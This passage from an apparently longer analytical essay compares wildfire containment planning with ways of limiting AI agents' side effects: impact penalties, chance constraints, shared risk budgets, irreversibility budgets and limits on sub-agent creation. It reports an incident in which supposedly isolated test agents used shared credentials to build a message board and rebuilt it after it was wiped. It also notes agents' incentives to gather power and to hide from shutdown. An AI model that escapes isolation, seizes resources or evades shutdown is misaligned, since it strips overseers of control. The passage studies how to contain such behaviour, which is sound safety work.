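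Liability therefore has the same weakness as an impact penalty that compares each year with inaction and counts only losses. In the earlier firebreak example, burning the gap reduced the expected loss, but a burner liable for escapes would still pay for 5.8 plots on average and might decide not to burn. Insurance spreads the cost of a rare disaster over many burns, but insurers have the same difficulty as a designer setting a penalty, because the records contain too few large escapes for either to work out what the average burn should cost.

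### Limiting the loss of control

Planners consider what a fire could destroy when deciding how much skill and backup a burn needs. The planning rules then limit the chance of losing control and preserve the means to respond. This approach differs from both liability and an impact penalty. The Taylor Canyon plan, for example, doesn't put a price on the houses at Bear Creek and weigh it against the value of the burn.

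Keeping a burn contained requires much less forecasting than calculating an impact penalty for it. A burn boss can measure the humidity, see whether fire has crossed the road, and call the backup crew to ask where they are. Calculating the penalty requires estimating everything an escape would eventually destroy, including in the rare fires that cause most of the damage.

The limits still depend on knowing the fuel and the weather, and the Hermits Peak crew lost control while following an approved plan. But the limits don't allow a crew to trade safety for a large enough reward. If the required backup becomes unavailable, the crew must secure the burn until it finds a replacement, no matter how valuable the burn is or how small the expected damage.

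## Containment as a condition on an agent's actions

The way crews plan a burn suggests that an AI agent should act only if, with high probability, the effect will stay small enough for the resources on hand to stop it. This rule combines fire practice and control theory. It is not an established method, and none of the experiments on impact penalties tested it.

For a fire, let L be the event that the fire outgrows the crew. The agent may take an action only if

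P(L) ≤ δ

where δ is a small probability that people choose in advance, such as 1%. The agent estimates P(L) from the fuel, the weather, the crew's size and arrival time, and its own later actions.

The condition applies at every step, so it covers leaving a fire as well as lighting one. In dry fuel, walking away from a plot that still holds heat would violate the condition, so the agent has to mop up first. The agent can also count on its own mop-up when deciding whether to light the plot, because the condition will still apply after ignition. Under a penalty with a stepwise baseline, the agent can't count on mopping up later.

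The rule should cover only fires that the agent started; otherwise the agent would have to fight every lightning fire. It also needs a fallback for when the wind rises and no available action meets the condition. The agent could then choose the action with the lowest P(L) and call for help.

### Safe sets

Control theorists study a similar problem when they ask from which states a controller can still keep a system out of danger. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin gave a general mathematical treatment in 2005, and work on the theory continues, for example in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026). *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac and colleagues, 2017) applies the approach to robots that learn.

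The method gives each state x a value V(x), which is the smallest safety margin the system will ever have from x onwards if the controller acts as well as possible and disturbances are as harmful as possible. The *safe set* contains every state where V(x) is at least zero. In the invented example, with m = 1.5, a crew of four and no random variation, the safe set contains every fire of up to 12 burning plots. If m is 1.2 today but the wind could raise it to 1.5 at any time, the limit is still 12 plots, even though the crew could hold 24 in today's weather.

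*Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) describes how a *safety filter* uses such a set. The filter lets a learning agent act freely as long as a backup controller could still bring the system to a state where a known controller can keep it safe. The backup plan for a burn would be to stop lighting, hold the line and mop up until no heat remained in the ground.

Krakovna and colleagues cite the 2005 and 2017 work and object that such methods don't measure the size of a disruption. This objection matters less for fire, because once a crew has lost control, the final size depends mainly on the fuel and the weather. But losing a fire on a small island is not as bad as losing one next to a town, so people would have to set a lower δ near the town.

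### From safe sets to probabilities

Embers start a random number of new fires, so even a fire of five plots has a tiny chance of overwhelming a crew of four that is already at work. A guarantee against the worst case is therefore too strict. A *chance constraint* instead limits the probability of failure.

Random variation also makes the 12-plot threshold much less safe than it looks. With Poisson offspring and m = 1.5, a crew of four facing 12 burning plots loses control of the fire about 42% of the time. The rate falls to about 4% at eight plots and about 0.9% at seven, so the largest acceptable fire at δ = 1% is seven plots.

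Limiting the risk of each burn also doesn't limit the risk of a whole programme. If each burn has a 0.5% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one in 100 escapes is about 40%. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes a shared risk budget for AI agents that create other agents. Before each dangerous action, a controller outside the agents deducts an upper bound on the probability that the action causes a catastrophe. If the deductions total at most δ, the probability of at least one catastrophe is also at most δ, even when the failures are related. With a budget of 10% for a season, an agent could light 20 burns at 0.5% each.

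The bounds must account for how the agent chooses its actions. Suppose half of all plots have no risk of escape and the other half have a 1% risk. A forecast of 0.5% for every plot is right on average. But if the agent always chooses the riskier plots because drier brush clears faster, its burns have a 1% risk and it uses up its budget twice as fast as forecast. Wang gives a general version of this example but doesn't show how to obtain valid bounds.

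A large agency would find a shared budget hard to apply. Several of the Forest Service's 4,500 burns escape each year, so it could keep the annual chance of any escape below 1% only by giving up most of its burning. Otherwise, it would need to define L as a more serious event, such as a fire reaching a town, or accept a higher δ.

### Three burns

In the first of three burns, the fuel is damp (m = 0.8) and nobody attends the fire. In the second, the fuel is dry (m = 1.5) and a crew of four arrives at step 6. In the third, the fuel is dry and no crew comes.

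In the second burn, about 40% of fires have gone out by step 6, but many of the rest are well above 12 burning plots. The average is 11.4, just below the threshold, which makes the burn appear safe. The next table shows how often the crew loses the fire for each crew arrival time.

| Crew arrives at step | Chance of losing the fire |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 4.5% |
| 4 | 13% |
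| 5 | 24% |
| 6 | 34% |
| Never | 58% |

With δ = 1%, the agent may light the damp plot but not the dry one, unless the crew can arrive within two steps.

The next table compares these verdicts with the two penalties. As before, clearing the plot earns 10 points, the scale factor is 10, and the agent averages its penalty over the possible outcomes. Relative reachability is undiscounted, burnt plots never recover, and the penalty applies once the fire is out. Attainable utility has one auxiliary function per plot, and the agent is the crew. In the last column, the agent does nothing during a rollout until the crew's arrival time.

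| Burn | Containment condition | Relative reachability penalty | Attainable utility penalty, no rollout | Attainable utility penalty, with rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damp, unattended | Allowed | 7.2 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Dry, crew at step 6 | Refused | 8.6 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
| Dry, unattended | Refused | 8.6 | 0.01 | 5.8 |

All these penalties are below ten points, so an agent using any of them would light all three fires. Raising β to between about 11.6 and 13.9 would make relative reachability rule out both dry burns and allow the damp one. But no value of β would distinguish a dry burn with a crew from one without, because the score has almost levelled off before the crew arrives. Attainable utility without a rollout can't distinguish between the burns, since it assumes perfect firefighting from the next step.

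With a rollout, attainable utility ranks the burns correctly, and any λ between about 29 and 2,000 gives the same results as the containment condition. But that range depends on the reward. If clearing the plot earned 1,000 points, an agent with λ = 30 would light all three fires, while the containment condition would still rule out both dry burns.

### Knowing how the effect spreads

Estimating P(L) requires knowing that fire spreads through brush and roughly how fast. Krakovna and colleagues accept that constraints work well when designers know exactly what an agent must avoid, but impact penalties were meant for cases where they don't.

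A list of the ways things spread would be much shorter than a list of everything they might damage. An agent that keeps its fire inside the planned boundary protects the barns, power lines and soil outside it, even if nobody mentioned them. The agent would still need to know about other self-amplifying processes, such as plant diseases, invasive species and computer worms.

Side effects can spread through a system in ways that surprise even the people who built it. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, in which test agents that were supposed to be isolated used shared credentials for a software repository to build a message board. The experiments were halted and the repository was wiped, but within two days newly started agents had built another board, on which about 1,200 agents exchanged messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent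 Systems* (2026) adds that an error in one organization's agent can reach another organization's agents by a route that the second organization can't see.

The objection therefore holds for unfamiliar kinds of spread. An agent that refused every action whose effects might spread would do very little, so a designer would still need a general penalty for unforeseen effects.

### Crews that do not arrive

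The condition also relies on resources that may not be there when the agent needs them. Suppose a crew that should arrive at step 2 fails to come to one burn in 50. The chance of losing the fire is then

0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 58% ≈ 1.7%

which is over the 1% limit. The crew would have to turn up for all but about one burn in 125. The agent can check on the crew before lighting, as a burn boss does, but the crew may still leave for another fire afterwards.

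Zhan and colleagues build response time into a system that contains faults among software agents. When one agent produces faulty output, the system traces which other agents have used it and looks for the least disruptive way to block the harmful actions that might follow. It counts a block only if

current time + planning allowance + expected delay < deadline

where the deadline is the earliest time the harmful action could occur. In a smart-home test, a median of seven faulty lamp commands had already gone through when a late alarm sounded, but 13 more were still preventable.

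The estimated delay can be wrong. The system assumed 400 milliseconds by default, but the slowest 1% of commands to the busiest site took at least about 2,300 milliseconds. Zhan and colleagues therefore put temporary holds on a wider area and release them only after the sites confirm the blocks. The equivalent for a burn would be to light nothing until the backup crew arrives, rather than rely on its estimated travel time.

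### Damage inside the line

A contained fire can still do harm, such as destroying a nest or filling a valley with smoke. A fire that a crew of four catches at step 6 burns about 87 plots on average before it goes out. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) make a similar point about software in *Can You Undo It?*, arguing that an action may cause serious harm even if someone can make up for it later.

A designer could deal with this by combining the condition with a penalty. Among the actions that satisfy P(L) ≤ δ, the agent would choose the one with the highest task reward minus β times the deviation. The penalty would then mostly handle effects of limited size, which is what it was designed for. The scale factor β would no longer have to be both high enough to prevent a catastrophe and low enough to permit ordinary work. The designer could also add a second limit, such as at most a 1% chance that the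 fire burns more than 20 plots.

### Reserves and power

An agent can meet the condition by lighting smaller fires or by gathering more resources. With m = 1.5, a crew of 20 raises the average containment threshold from 12 burning plots to 60. An agent trying to burn more would therefore have a reason to acquire water tankers, bulldozers and authority over other people's crews. Turner and colleagues designed the attainable utility penalty partly to discourage such gains in power, and it applies even to filling a water tank.

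Penalizing only losses would let the agent fill its tank, but it would also remove the penalty for hiding from shutdown. It would be better to let people decide what reserves the agent has. The agent would treat the assigned crew as fixed, and if the crew were too small, it would light a smaller fire or none.

People could also keep control of the reserves. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar separation of duties to software agents. An agent can grant permissions to the agents it creates, within its own limits, but cannot grant itself new ones. Likewise, an agent managing a burn could ask a human dispatcher for a crew but not command one.

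This reduces the conflict but does not remove it, because the less control the agent has over its reserves, the more it depends on someone else to send them. The choice is easier when the reserves can do only one job. A full water tank, for example, is useful against fire and gives an agent little power over people.

### Limits on totals for software agents

Several proposals from 2026 apply related limits to AI agents that spend money, change files or run computer systems. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) caps the total irreversibility of a military agent's actions. Each action gets an irreversibility score between 0 and 1, and when the sum reaches a budget set by the commander, the agent must pause until a person authorizes it to continue. A second budget covers the whole group of agents. In Sahoo's example, eight drones each have a budget of 5, but the group's budget is only 25.

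Because the score applies to the action, it does not increase if the action's effects later grow. A spark that burns a valley uses no more of the budget than one that goes out, unless someone foresaw the difference and scored them differently.

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) charge each action to a budget according to the loss likely to remain after any recovery, over a set period and at a chosen level of confidence. In a simulation, 50 purchasing agents could each spend up to $50,000 per order, and their company would tolerate $250,000 of exposure. When a price alert led them all to try to buy at once, checks on individual orders approved every purchase, and exposure averaged 2.4 times the limit. With 1,000 agents it reached 48 times the limit, whereas a shared budget kept it to about half the limit.

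Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tested a circuit breaker that stopped all the agents once their losses reached the limit. When the breaker detected losses 50 steps late, the losses reached 2.2 times the limit because the orders had already gone through. Similarly, a fire crew that arrives late can't prevent the spread that has already happened.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's proposed charge can include growth if the period is long enough and the forecast is right. But their simulation charges for the 95th percentile of loss. Only about one Forest Service burn in 1,000 escapes, so the 95th percentile of land lost to escapes is zero and the budget would charge nothing for them. The method also underestimates losses that share a cause. When the event that triggered the purchases also cut the average share of money recovered from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the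 accounts still showed them within it. Similarly, a dry wind could make every fire burning that day harder to stop.

Other proposals limit the *blast radius*, meaning how much of a system an action could affect. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) assigns each resource a fixed value at deployment and caps the total that a chain of agents can use up. The values don't change if damage spreads further than expected.

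*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) does count spread, by adding up the services within three connections of the one an agent changes and weighting each by its traffic and its probability of failing. In a pilot study, effects beyond three connections made up less than 2% of the total damage. The same cutoff would be far too short for the dry fire, which reaches an average of only eight of its 1,000 plots after three steps.

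### Classes of action

Actions can also be sorted by whether anyone can undo them. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes: actions that change nothing, actions with an exact inverse, actions that someone can compensate for, and irreversible actions. Creating a file has an exact inverse, and someone can compensate for a mistaken email by sending a correction. The classes don't measure how much an effect grows, so lighting damp brush and lighting dry brush would both count as irreversible.

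Waghmare and Sufi use five classes and look more closely at what happens between an action and its reversal. An action counts as fully restorable only if someone has recorded the previous state, the agent can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or used the changed version. In one of their tests, an agent edited a file and a person then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but erased the person's work too.

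Their third requirement partly accounts for spread, because a message that outsiders have read can lead to further effects. But the class doesn't measure how large those effects become, and their tests don't show that it works when a change sets off hidden automated processes.

Eisenach and colleagues come closer to containment. Their system lets an agent act without review if it can undo the action or if a permission has limited the action's reach in advance. For example, an agent may send code to a server listed in its permission, even though it can't take the code back. The permission limits where the agent sends the code, but not what other people or programs do with it afterwards.

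### Agents that create agents

An agent that creates other agents can start a growing process directly. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, list 12 classes of action, mostly graded by reversibility. They put delegating work and creating sub-agents in a separate class, labelled "amplifying", and describe changes to permissions and infrastructure as both irreversible and risk-amplifying. These labels identify actions that can lead to growth, but don't show how fast the growth would be or when control would fail. Their list of controls that an institution can test includes limits on cascading failures.

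A simple control is to limit how many generations of sub-agents can exist. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) sets a default limit of three levels. This stops endless growth but can still allow many agents, since ten sub-agents per agent would give 1,000 at the third level. *LCM* (2026) sets no depth limit but requires a sub-agent that delegates work to state which part it is handing over and which part it will do itself, so it can't pass on the whole task. Eisenach and colleagues make each parent agent lend part of its computing budget to its sub-agents, so creating more agents doesn't increase the total budget.

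In Wang's model, if an agent creates m candidate sub-agents on average, and each has probability s of receiving authority to take dangerous actions, the growth factor for authority is R = ms. An agent can safely create many sub-agents if it gives few of them authority. When R is below 1, the expected number of agents with authority, including the first, is 1/(1 − R), the same formula as for the expected number of plots burned by a fire in damp fuel.

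Wang calculated the chance of at least one catastrophe when each agent with authority has a 0.5% chance of causing one. The result was 1.2% for R = 0.6, 9.7% for R = 1 and 52% for R = 1.4. For R = 1.4, making each agent 500 times safer only lowered the chance to 51%, because the number of agents can keep growing until one fails when R is above 1.

This calculation measures growth in the number of agents after the first one acts, but not the harm from any single action. Wang requires the risk bound for a lasting permission to cover all of that permission's later effects, so whoever sets the bound would still have to forecast how far a fire would spread.
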